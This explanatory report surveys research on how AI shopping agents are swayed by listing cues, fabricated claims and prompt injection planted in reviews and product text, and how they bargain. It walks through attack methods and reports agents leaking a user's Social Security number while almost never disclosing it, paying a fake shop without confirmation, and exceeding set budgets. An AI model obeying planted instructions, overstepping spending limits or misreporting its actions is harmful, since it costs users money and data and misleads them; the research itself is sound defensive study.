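| Each unit has a printed serial number | 99% | 2.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 95% | 1.6% |

At equal prices, a remark about serial numbers swayed GPT-4o as much as an expert recommendation, but it only broke ties and stopped working once the product cost about 2% more. The claim of 10,000 customers offset a price 12.9% higher, or $12.90 on a $100 product. A seller could therefore charge $110 for headphones with this claim and still win most choices against an otherwise matching pair at $100. Unless the claim is evidence of something the user values, each of those sales leaves the user $10 worse off.

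A seller can use the same method to pick the most profitable sentence. Buecheler and colleagues scored nine cues on each of five pairs of headphones, then retested the best cue for each pair. In the retest, the chosen cues had a price-equivalent 13.3 percentage points above the average of all nine. Wording had a smaller effect. With GPT-4o, twelve truthful rewrites of one description had price-equivalents ranging from 2.3% to 8.0%, even though all contained the same facts and cues.

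Other models gave different results for the same headphones. The last column compares "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The researchers separately audited TypeSafe AI's Jev, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

| Model | Over 100,000 customers | Expert recommendation | Few left in stock | "Keep" against "returns" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
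| GPT-4o | 21.4% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.0% | 1.6% | 0% or less | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 4.0% | 0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1% | 14.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jev | 15.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0% |

A cue's price-equivalent depends on both how strongly the cue sways the model and how little the model responds to price, so these figures can't be used to rank the models by gullibility. Amazon's Nova Micro was extremely insensitive to price. When offered two identical products without any cue, it chose the one that cost 10% more in 44% of trials. It also kept choosing headphones with the stronger popularity claims at more than double the price, but this reflects its neglect of prices more than the strength of the claims.

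The percentages are also imprecise. For GPT-4o, the claim of 10,000 customers was equivalent to a price difference of 10% on one pair of headphones and more than 26% on another. Rephrasing the shopping request changed the price-equivalents of the strongest cues by up to about eight percentage points, but the ranking of the four popularity claims stayed the same under every phrasing.

The audit also measured how large a price difference position could offset, and its result seems to contradict the mock shop's. When the products carried no cue, appearing first was worth at most a 3.2% difference in price on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. In the mock shop, Allouah and colleagues estimated that moving from the bottom row to the top was worth roughly a doubling of the price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. The models and page layouts differ, but the choice of products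 probably explains much of the gap. When two products differ only in price, a small saving decides the choice. The mock shop's products also differed in brand and features, so price was one consideration among several. The mock shop estimate also extrapolates a fitted curve well beyond ordinary price differences. Most real shopping is more like the mock shop, so a cue may be worth more there than in the audit's matched pairs.

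### Useful information or bias

An agent that pays more for a popular product may be acting sensibly. A pair of headphones that 10,000 people have bought is less likely to be bad, and a careful human shopper might pay extra for that reassurance. Buecheler and colleagues accept this and do not treat a price-equivalent as proof of irrational bias.

Some of GPT-4o's choices look like a response to the information in a listing, not just to praise. On headphones, "A popular choice" was worth only 0.7% and a claim of 1,000 customers only 1.3%, far less than the claims of 10,000 and 100,000. Expert recommendations were worth more when the expertise matched the product. A recommendation from audio experts was worth 19.8% on headphones but 1.9% on a coffee machine, where one from coffee experts was worth 21.6%.

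To separate information from presentation, the researchers stated the same fact about both products in different forms. In one test, they wrote that 25% of shoppers in the category had chosen one product and that 1 in 4 had chosen the other. In another, they gave one product a rating of 4.8 out of 5 and the other 9.6 out of 10. An agent that weighs only the facts should not pay extra for either version, and GPT-4o did not do so for headphones, where both price-equivalents were 0%.

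GPT-4o failed the third test, which compared a product labelled "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" with one labelled "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", two descriptions of the same return rate. At equal prices, it chose the first product 72% of the time. That share fell to 50% only when the first product cost 22.3% more, or $22.30 extra on a $100 pair of headphones. With coffee machines, GPT-4o still favoured the first product when it cost 26% more, the largest price difference the researchers tried.

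Both sentences imply the same return rate, so GPT-4o has little reason to spend another $22 for the friendlier wording. A shop that brings up returns may be hinting at a problem, as people sometimes do, but the hint is too vague to justify the extra money. The table also shows that the mistake is avoidable, since Llama 3.3 70B and Jev would pay nothing extra.

It is not yet known how much of the premium for popularity and expert claims is bias. To find out, researchers would have to compare what a claim is worth to a buyer with what the agent pays for it. In the audit's published example, both products already showed 4.4 stars from 4,400 ratings, so the claim of 10,000 customers added only a little evidence of popularity. The researchers also treated every cue as true. A claim invented by a seller would look the same to the model, so it would earn the same premium unless the agent checked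 it.

### Sales tactics that fail

Not every sales tactic works on AI shopping agents. In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Sabbah and Acar (2026) tested eight common promotional tactics on four AI models. Only product ratings consistently influenced the models in much the same way as they influence human buyers. Scarcity cues and crossed-out prices had inconsistent or negative effects.

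According to the Global Retail Alliance, the researchers had two OpenAI models (GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini) and two Google models (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each choose among products in a grid. Bazaarvoice's *Why AI agents trust reviews* reports more than 16,000 simulated choices and also lists countdown timers, vouchers and bundles among the tactics whose effects varied widely between models. Bazaarvoice sells review services and stands to gain from the finding about ratings, but the research article's abstract supports that finding.

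In the other experiments, low-stock messages mostly did little to help a product or hurt it. In the mock shop, a low-stock tag made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to choose a product and had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. In the price audit, when prices were equal, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose headphones with only a few left in stock 19% of the time. GPT-4o chose them 95% of the time but would pay only 1.6% more for them. Each experiment tried only one form of the low-stock message, so a better-worded one might work.

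In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Online Shoppers Aren't Falling for Exploding Deals*, the researcher Lamberton reports that countdown clocks did not make people more likely to buy online. She and her colleagues think shoppers recognise the clock as a sales tactic and resent it. A countdown timer that fails to sway an agent therefore doesn't show that agents resist pressure better than people do.

Given the contrary evidence, a seller cannot expect one trick to work on every agent. However, large popularity claims worked on most of the models in the price audit, and a seller could test its listings against the models its customers use.

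Such a test may not stay valid for long. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row of the mock shop to favoring the top, and its purchases shifted substantially between products. The format of the data can also matter. In ordinary text, the claim of 10,000 customers affected Jev's choices as much as a 2.0% price difference. When Buecheler and colleagues supplied the same headphone listings as structured data, that figure rose to 10.8%.

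## When sellers make false claims or plant instructions

The experiments on listings mostly used claims that the researchers treated as true. A dishonest seller can also invent evidence, such as an award, a safety certificate or thousands of happy customers. It can also use prompt injection, which means planting an instruction in the text that the agent reads.

A seller can mislead the agent's judgement with fabricated evidence or bypass it with a planted instruction. An agent that always correctly identified who wrote each sentence would ignore the instruction, but it would still accept an invented award as real unless it checked with the awarding organisation.

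### Why a model can mistake page text for an instruction

Well-built database software sends commands and data separately, so a customer's name cannot act as a command even if it looks like one. Language models have no such separation. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a web agent cannot reliably treat the user's words as instructions and page text as only data.

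Developers label the parts of a model's input that come from the user and train the model to give them priority. But the labels are just more input, and the model learns this priority from examples, so unusual text can override it.

Developers also cannot simply forbid an agent to follow instructions on web pages, because a useful agent has to follow some of them. For example, a shop may tell buyers to choose a size before adding a shirt to the basket. The model has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's request, and an attacker can write a harmful instruction that seems to serve it.

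### A simulated market with agents on both sides

Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace to study what happens when both customers and businesses use agents. Each customer has a buying agent, and each business has a selling agent. The customers either order from Mexican restaurants or hire contractors, and all the people, businesses and prices are invented.

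The smaller version has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer wants one to three items, plus one or two extras such as outdoor seating. Many businesses sell the right items, but only some of them also offer the right extras. The agents have five actions:

- **Search** gives the customer's agent the names and descriptions of businesses.
- **Send a text message** lets either side ask or answer questions.
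- **Send an order proposal** lets the business's agent offer specific items, quantities and prices.
- **Send a payment** lets the customer's agent accept a proposal.
- **Receive** lets either side collect what the other has sent.

A business cannot approach a customer first, so its description has to attract the enquiry.

The researchers measure consumer welfare by adding up the customer's gain, V × F − P, over all completed purchases. V is the value of meeting the customer's need, F is how well the order fits that need, and P is the price. They set V at twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $20 on average, V is $40, and the right order at $20 leaves a gain of $20. The same order from a restaurant without the requested outdoor seating has a fit of zero, so the customer loses $20. Each buying agent also had the average total price of its items, a reference price that a real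 agent would have to find for itself.

When sellers were honest, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 achieved more welfare than a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right items, even though they had to write their own search queries. When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare.

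### Fake credentials, fake popularity and planted orders

For the manipulation experiment, the team wrote five dishonest business descriptions and an honest one for comparison. Three contained fabricated evidence: invented awards and certificates in one, invented reviews and customer numbers in another, and warnings that competitors were unsafe in the third. The other two contained prompt injections. The weaker one was disguised as a system instruction to choose the business. The stronger one was disguised as an emergency notice, with invented scandals about named rivals and an order to avoid them. The team then counted how many of three possible payments went to the dishonest business.

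| Model | Fabricated evidence | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger version |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the dishonest business | Often received every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Fake credentials and popularity both worked | Often received every payment |
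| Qwen3-4B | Fake credentials and popularity both worked | Often received every payment |
| Qwen3-14B | Too few purchases to judge | Too few purchases to judge |

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the stronger injection appears to have cut the average number of payments to honest restaurants to 1.6 out of three. In their online summary, Bansal and colleagues go further than in the paper, reporting that GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B sent every payment to the dishonest business under injection. They also identify the fully resistant model as Claude Sonnet 4 in the summary but Sonnet 4.5 in the paper.

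GPT-4.1's resistance to fake popularity is surprising, because Cherep and colleagues found that adding a single sentence changed its choices far more than people's. The difference may come from the task. In the simulated market, the agent had a checklist of requirements, knew the average price and could question the business, so it may have relied less on a flattering description.

These results count payments rather than losses, but a seller that receives every payment regardless of merit has no reason to keep its price down.

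### The first offer usually wins

An agent can also make a bad purchase because a seller answered quickly. First-proposal bias is the tendency to accept the first offer instead of comparing it with later ones. Every model that managed to shop in the simulated market showed this bias. The table gives the shares from one published set of tests.

| Model | Chose first offer | Chose second offer | Chose third offer |
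|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality. Dividing the first offer's share of selections by the third's gives 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12 for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-4.1 fell below that range when hiring contractors, taking the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

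The exact ratios are also uncertain. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one-fifteenth, so each row may be based on as few as 15 purchases. If so, one more sale for the third offer would halve Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio. The ratios don't show how poor a quick offer can be before an agent rejects it.

The order of the search results mattered much less. When three identical businesses were listed, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often, although Qwen3-4B picked the last one 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors. An agent sees all the search results at once, but it receives offers one by one, so it has to decide to wait for more offers before it can compare them.

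### More search results, worse purchases

When the researchers raised the number of search results from three to 100 in the larger restaurant market, welfare fell for all five models they tested, even though an agent can read 100 listings faster than a person can read three.

| Model | Fall in consumer welfare |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | about 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 21% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 44% |
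| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.4% |

The figures for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash come from rounded totals in the online summary. GPT-5 might do better at its normal reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4's total fell from about 1,800 to 600, or from roughly $18 to $6 per customer, averaged over 100 customers.

Most of the models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, so a longer list mainly gave them more chances to contact the wrong ones. According to Bansal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 often messaged businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, which contacted more than a hundred businesses, did worse with a long list than with a short one.

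The researchers suggest, but have not directly tested, a link with first-proposal bias. Conversations with unsuitable businesses add to the text the model must keep track of, and make it more likely that the agent receives a poor offer first and accepts it.

A dishonest seller could exploit both weaknesses. It could open dozens of storefronts with slightly different descriptions, so that its listings crowd the search results and the agent contacts fewer honest shops. Its selling agents could answer each enquiry immediately with a complete offer, before a more careful rival has checked its stock. This attack needs no planted instruction, so a filter for prompt injection would miss it. The Microsoft experiments did not combine the two steps. A marketplace could weaken the attack by limiting storefronts or holding back offers until several have arrived.

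### Planted text in a working web shop

Agents in the simulated market exchanged structured messages, but many real agents click through web pages. Wang and colleagues studied web-browsing agents with StakeBench, a set of attacks in a test shop with a working search, basket and checkout. They built it to show whom an attack harms, which earlier benchmarks left out. The attackers could write only reviews, ratings and product information, as ordinary customers or sellers can. They tested two agent programs, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often text planted in the shop achieved the attacker's goal.

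| Agent program | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | 41.7% | 68.6% |
| BrowserUse | 53.0% | 53.9% |

Switching from GPT-5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash made NanoBrowser much easier to attack but hardly affected BrowserUse, so users cannot judge how safe a shopping agent is from its model alone.

Some of these successful attacks aimed to damage a competing seller or the marketplace rather than cause a bad purchase. Those aimed at users sought to cause unwanted purchases, alter orders or leak personal data. They succeeded about half the time with either agent program. The agent's work on the original task suffered noticeably in fewer than one run in five, so a user who checks only whether the task was done would often miss the attack.

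Attacks meant to cause unwanted purchases worked best when the promoted product was close to what the user had asked for. When the product was in the same category, the attacks succeeded in 71% of BrowserUse runs and 79% of NanoBrowser runs, averaged over the two models. When it was from another category, the rates were 31% and 28%.

Better navigation alone could make an agent easier to hijack. The purchase attack succeeded against BrowserUse in 70.8% of runs that began at the shop's home page and 97.2% of runs that began at the planted text. Some of the home-page runs failed for reasons unrelated to the attack before the agent reached the planted text.

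GPT-5 also showed some ability to check a review's text against its star rating. The researchers planted a review meant to make the agent cancel an order and gave it a rating that contradicted its negative tone. The attack's success rate dropped from 55.6% to 19.4% with GPT-5 but stayed at 86.1% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. This offers little lasting protection, because an attacker who writes a review also picks its rating and can make the two match.

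GPT-5 judged which attacks succeeded, and it agreed with human reviewers in about 91% of the cases they checked. The benchmark covers models from 2025 and does not test any defences.

### Tests by two security companies

In *Can AI Shopping Agents Be Trusted?*, Kankaala describes a similar but smaller test at the security company F-Secure. She built a mock marketplace and a shopping agent that ran on an older version of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap model. The agent's memory held the user's address, card details, date of birth and part of a Social Security number. Its task was to buy a well-reviewed spring coat at the best price and to do everything automatically.

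A review of one coat promised a discount code on an outside website, which asked for personal details. In 12 of 100 runs, the agent visited the site and submitted the user's name, date of birth and Social Security number. It almost never mentioned the disclosure in its final report. In the other 88 runs, it did not open the site and either ignored the offer or made up a code. The harm was a data leak rather than a bad purchase, but a planted review could steer an agent to a fake checkout in the same way.

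Kankaala reports that Haiku did not seem to follow blunt commands to ignore its earlier instructions. The discount worked better because it fit the request for a good deal, which matches the StakeBench finding about similar products.

F-Secure sells security products and benefits if shopping agents look dangerous. Kankaala openly says she chose a weak model and wrote deliberately vague instructions. She defends these choices by predicting that companies will run shopping agents on cheap models to save money.

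Guardio, a company that sells protection against scams, tested whether an agent would pay a fake shop (The Hacker News, 2025). According to Guardio's *Scamlexity*, its researchers used one prompt to an AI website builder to create an imitation Walmart store. They opened the store in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, and asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the order without asking for confirmation. In others, it refused or left the payment to the user.

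The deception in Guardio's test was the fake shop itself, with no planted instructions. In the real frauds described earlier, AI systems recommended fake shops and people then paid them. The test shows that an agent could make the payment instead, but the tester had already opened the fake shop, so Comet did not have to choose it over a real one.

Guardio does not say how many runs ended in a payment, so readers cannot tell how common the failure was. It also does not say which model Comet used. By contrast, in a journalist's check, Comet filled a basket but would not enter personal or payment details, according to iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say*. Both accounts can be accurate if Comet's behaviour varied from run to run, as Guardio reports.

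### Results for 2026 models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety document published with the model in July, has the most useful comparison of newer models. It uses a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI testing bodies and several developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and control of a computer screen. Its 1,130 attacks come from a public competition and worked well against several models. Some of the attacks are meant to trigger unintended payments, though none of the scenarios is specifically about shopping.

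| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran this comparison and its own models performed best, so an independent repeat would be useful. However, the set-up does not obviously favour them, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models through public services that may include some. Luna and Terra are less capable versions of GPT-5.6 than Sol, and their higher rates support Kankaala's worry about companies choosing cheaper models.

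A single attempt to hijack an agent succeeded 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5. If every attempt against Sol had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be about 38% (1 − 0.969¹⁵). The measured rate was 20%, which suggests that successes cluster in certain scenarios. A seller gets another attempt each time an agent reads its listing. At the single-attempt rates, a listing read by 10,000 agents would hijack about 310 of them if they ran on Sol and 20 if they ran on Opus 5, assuming the seller's attack was as good as those in the benchmark.

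Tests of browser agents more closely resemble shopping. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% attack success rate across 129 browser scenarios for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software. The technology site VentureBeat reported a rate of about 31% for Claude Opus 4.8 before safeguards. The newer figure appears to include safeguards, which can account for much of such a drop. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic cut the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4% by adding improved safeguards to the same model.

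Agents that control a computer screen have improved too. VentureBeat reported that attackers given 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards in February 2026. Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in one of 14 scenarios, or 7%, though the attacking software may have changed between the two tests.

Claude models have therefore become much harder to hijack, while the GPT-5.6 models remain noticeably easier to hijack. Further comparisons are difficult because developers disclose so little. VentureBeat's survey of safety documents found one published injection test from OpenAI for GPT-5.5, which covered links to outside services and used known attacks, and none from Google for Gemini 3. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

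All these 2026 figures measure whether a model obeys planted instructions. A model that scores 0% could still believe a seller's false claim and pay extra for a phone with an invented award.

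## How a seller bargains an agent into paying more

A product page usually shows every visitor the same price, but in a negotiation the seller can hear what the agent says before naming a price. The seller gains most by learning how much the user can spend. Researchers have tested this by putting AI agents on both sides of a sale.

### A bargaining test with nine models

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents haggle over real vehicles, homes and electronic devices. They tested nine models (o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5), each as both buyer and seller, against itself and the other eight. They collected 100 products, drew 50 at random and ran each one with five budgets.

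Both agents know the product's features and retail price. Only the seller's agent knows the wholesale price, and only the buyer's agent knows the budget. GPT-4o estimated the wholesale prices, since sellers may not publish them. The buyer's agent is instructed to get the lowest price it can and reject anything over budget. The seller's agent is instructed to get the highest price it can and never go below wholesale.

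The buyer's agent starts the negotiation, then takes turns with the seller. After each round, GPT-4o records the latest price and judges whether the buyer's agent has accepted, has refused or is still negotiating. A negotiation that reaches 30 rounds without a decision counts as a refusal.

The table applies the five budgets to the earlier example of a phone listed at $1,000, assuming the shop paid $800 for it.

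| Budget level | How the researchers set it | Budget for the phone |
|---|---|---|
| High | 120% of the retail price | $1,200 |
| Retail | The retail price | $1,000 |
| Mid | Halfway between retail and wholesale | $900 |
| Wholesale | The wholesale price | $800 |
| Low | 80% of the wholesale price | $640 |

When the buyer's budget is $640, no price can satisfy both sides, so the buyer's agent should walk away. Zhu and colleagues included this budget to see whether the agent would.

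Three of their measures matter most for the user:

- **Price reduction rate** = (retail price − final price) / retail price
- **Out-of-budget rate** = deals above the budget / all negotiations
- **Overpayment rate** = deals above the retail price / all deals

A $1,000 phone bought for $960 has a price reduction rate of 4%, and one bought for $1,150 has a rate of −15%. If the buyer's budget is $1,200, the second purchase raises the overpayment rate but not the out-of-budget rate.

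### From a $1,000 listing to a $1,150 deal

Overpayment happened mostly when the buyer had the high budget. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and both Qwen2.5 models overpaid to some degree, while the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not. When the researchers read a sample of the conversations, they found that overpayment often followed the same sequence. With invented details for the phone, it runs like this:

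1. The user's agent has $1,200 to spend. It says that it likes the phone and asks whether the $1,000 price is negotiable.
2. The seller asks what budget the agent has in mind. Shop assistants often ask this, and it sounds like an offer of help.
3. The agent replies that it can spend up to $1,200, although its instructions say not to reveal the budget unless necessary.
4. The seller anchors on that figure, which means that it uses $1,200 as the starting point for the rest of the negotiation. It asks for $1,180.
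5. The agent requests a discount, and the seller comes down to $1,150.
6. The agent sees that $1,150 is less than $1,200 and accepts.

The agent has paid $150 more than the listed price, though it seems to have saved $50. The user loses $50 on the purchase but would have gained $100 at the listed price. The agent's instructions included the retail price from the start, so it didn't lack information.

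The buyer agents may not have been told explicitly to keep their budgets secret. Zhu and colleagues write that the prompt explicitly prohibited disclosing the budget, and their summary of the prompt includes that rule. But the full prompt in the appendix only instructs the agent not to reveal its "internal thoughts or strategy". If the researchers used the appendix version, the agents ignored a vaguer instruction than the paper describes.

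The experiment also doesn't prove that disclosure caused the overpayment, since a model that reveals its budget may be bad at judging prices too. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) isolates the effect of disclosure by giving the seller the buyer's limit in some negotiations and withholding it in others. Economic theory predicts that the better-informed side will get more of the gain from the deal.

### Deals over budget

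Some agents also broke the one limit they had clear orders to respect.

| Buyer's model | Out-of-budget rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% |
| o3 | 2.73% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% |

No model exceeded a budget that was at or above the retail price, so all the violations came from the three lower budgets, which made up three-fifths of the negotiations. On those budgets alone, the violation rate works out to about 20% for Qwen2.5-7B and 10% for GPT-3.5.

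GPT-4o-mini had the best record on budgets, yet it was one of the models that overpaid when it had money to spare.

*The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an article from HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that typically cost $1,000. The buyer's agent agreed to pay $900, which was 10% below the usual price but $400 more than the buyer had planned to spend.

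### Bigger budgets, smaller discounts

An agent can overpay without exceeding the retail price. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with budgets at or above retail tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below the budget, even though they were instructed to get the lowest price possible. The researchers call this early settlement. Across all the models, the average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest, or nearly $90 on a $1,000 phone.

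Part of this gap arises because a budget below the listing price forces a discount. If the budget is $900, any deal within it is at least 10% below the $1,000 listing, however little effort the agent makes. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the gap comes from this and how much from weak bargaining. Either way, the spending limit a user sets can affect the price. One response, covered in a later section, is to hide the budget from the negotiating model.

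When the budget was very low, some agents kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum, until the 30 rounds ran out. Zhu and colleagues call this a negotiation deadlock and found it mostly among weaker models with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. A deadlock wastes time and computing power, but it costs the user much less than buying the phone for more than they can afford.

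### The cost of a weaker agent

Zhu and colleagues estimated what users lose when the seller has a better model than they do. They used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. When R1 played both sides, the buyer got an average discount of 6.11%. Against the same seller, the average discount was 5.08% with Qwen2.5-14B as the buyer, 3.14% with Qwen2.5-7B and 2.99% with GPT-3.5. The researchers calculate that the weaker buyers paid between 1.1% and about 2% more.

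The products in this comparison included homes, and the average payment was about $1.4 million, so the 2% figure mostly reflects the most expensive items. The average discounts suggest a larger difference on ordinary goods. A $1,000 phone would sell for $939 with a 6.11% discount and $970 with a 2.99% discount, which is 3.3% more.

The seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's model did. Changing the buyer's model moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. A user who pays for a better agent may therefore gain less than a shop that does the same.

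### Meeting in the middle

Researchers had seen signs of poor bargaining in older models. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of negotiation games called NegotiationArena and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 on them. In one game, the seller knows how much an object cost to make, the buyer knows how much it is worth to them, and the two bargain over the price.

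In 100 games between GPT-4 agents, a higher opening price usually came with a higher final price. The rank correlation was 0.716, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together. Bianchi and colleagues attribute this to anchoring. But some of the correlation may come from differences in the sellers' production costs, since a seller with high costs has good reason to start and finish high.

GPT-4 also tended to make each new offer close to the midpoint of the last two, which benefits a seller who opens with an extreme price. If the user's agent offers $900 for the phone, the midpoint is $950 when the seller asks for $1,000, but $1,100 when the seller asks for $1,300.

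When the researchers made the object worth about ten times its production cost to the buyer, GPT-4 offered more than the seller's opening price in 41% of trials. An ordinary buyer did so in 11%. Telling the agent to be self-interested made no significant difference. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 treated meeting the seller in the middle as necessary, even when the asking price was already a bargain. A high private valuation could therefore cost the user money even if the seller never asks about the budget.

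In the standard version of the game, however, GPT-4 got the lowest prices of any buyer, and most pairs of models settled below the midpoint between the seller's cost and the object's value to the buyer.

### Emotional pressure

A negotiator can also try to influence the other side's mood. In the NegotiationArena tests, a GPT-4 agent that pretended to be desperate improved its results by 20% against an ordinary GPT-4 agent. In the price game, the agent pretending to be desperate was the buyer.

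*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) searched for the sequence of emotions that would save a buyer's agent the most money in the fewest rounds. At each turn, the software assigns the agent anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise or a neutral state. It tries many sequences, keeps the best, then combines and randomly alters them before trying again. The team tested GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 in every pairing on 20 bargaining scenarios drawn from Craigslist, with prices from $50 to $5,000.

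In all nine pairings, the evolved sequences saved buyers more than ordinary bargaining or a single fixed emotion did. In one series of tests, average savings on the seller's opening price rose from 11.4% after one round of evolution to 41.7% after five. As sellers, GPT-5-mini conceded more readily to anger and disgust, and DeepSeek-V3.1 to sadness and fear. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely reacted to any fixed emotion but still conceded more to the evolved sequences.

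These results show that a change of tone can change the price a model accepts. They don't show that sellers can do the same to shopping agents, because only the buyers received emotional instructions. According to one passage, sellers learned high-pressure tactics, such as threatening to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds, and made false claims about demand. This seems to conflict with a method that trained only buyers. The seller models may have used these tactics unprompted, and the passage gives no figures for how well they worked. A seller could run the same kind of search against buyers' agents, but the study did not test this.

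### Working out a secret budget

An agent that refuses to state its budget can still reveal it by how it bargains. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) lists four clues: the agent's reply speed, the size of its concessions, how they change over time, and the number of rounds it takes to settle. An agent that jumps from $900 to $1,050 for the phone probably has plenty left, while one that moves from $900 to $940, then $955, then $960 seems to be near its limit. The study considers an observer who only watches the negotiation, and notes that a seller could learn more by choosing offers that test the agent.

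A skilled seller can use buyers' bids to choose which buyer to press. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trained a selling agent by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good outcomes. In one example, three buyers wanted a baby product with a list price of $34.99, and the seller held to that price with all of them. Two stayed near their opening bids. The third went from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, where the seller closed the deal. That buyer had the highest budget of the three, $38.37, which the seller couldn't see. The buyer didn't overpay, since the price was still below list, but the seller could tell from its rising bids that it was the one to press.

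A seller may be able to get a higher price just by noticing how an agent words its messages. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) argues that these messages can hint at what the user would pay, because the agent draws on what it knows about the user when writing them. For example, an agent that knows its user is a surgeon might ask about the premium headphones first. An agent told to keep a $200 budget confidential could withhold the number and still give such hints.

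### Newer models

Models have become better at negotiating since the Zhu study. In *PieArena* (2026), GPT-5 matched or beat business-school students who had taken a semester of negotiation classes. But sellers can use these models too, and some newer models still do better as sellers than as buyers.

Liu, Gu and Song (2026), in *AgenticPay*, tested five models on 111 negotiation tasks, from used phones to business acquisitions. The buyer has a secret maximum price and the seller a secret minimum, and both have instructions to keep these confidential. The scores reward reaching a deal, reaching it quickly, and getting a good share of the gap between the two limits. The buyer's share is

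(buyer's maximum − price) / (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum)

If the buyer would pay at most $1,200 for the phone and the seller would accept no less than $800, a price of $1,150 would give the buyer 12.5% of the gap and the seller 87.5%.

| Model | Score as seller | Score as buyer | Deals reached | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.1 | 63.5 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.1 | 58.5 | 100% | 0% |
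| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.3 | 61.1 | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.9 | 47.6 | 79.3% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.3 | 25.2 | 51.4% | 48.6% |

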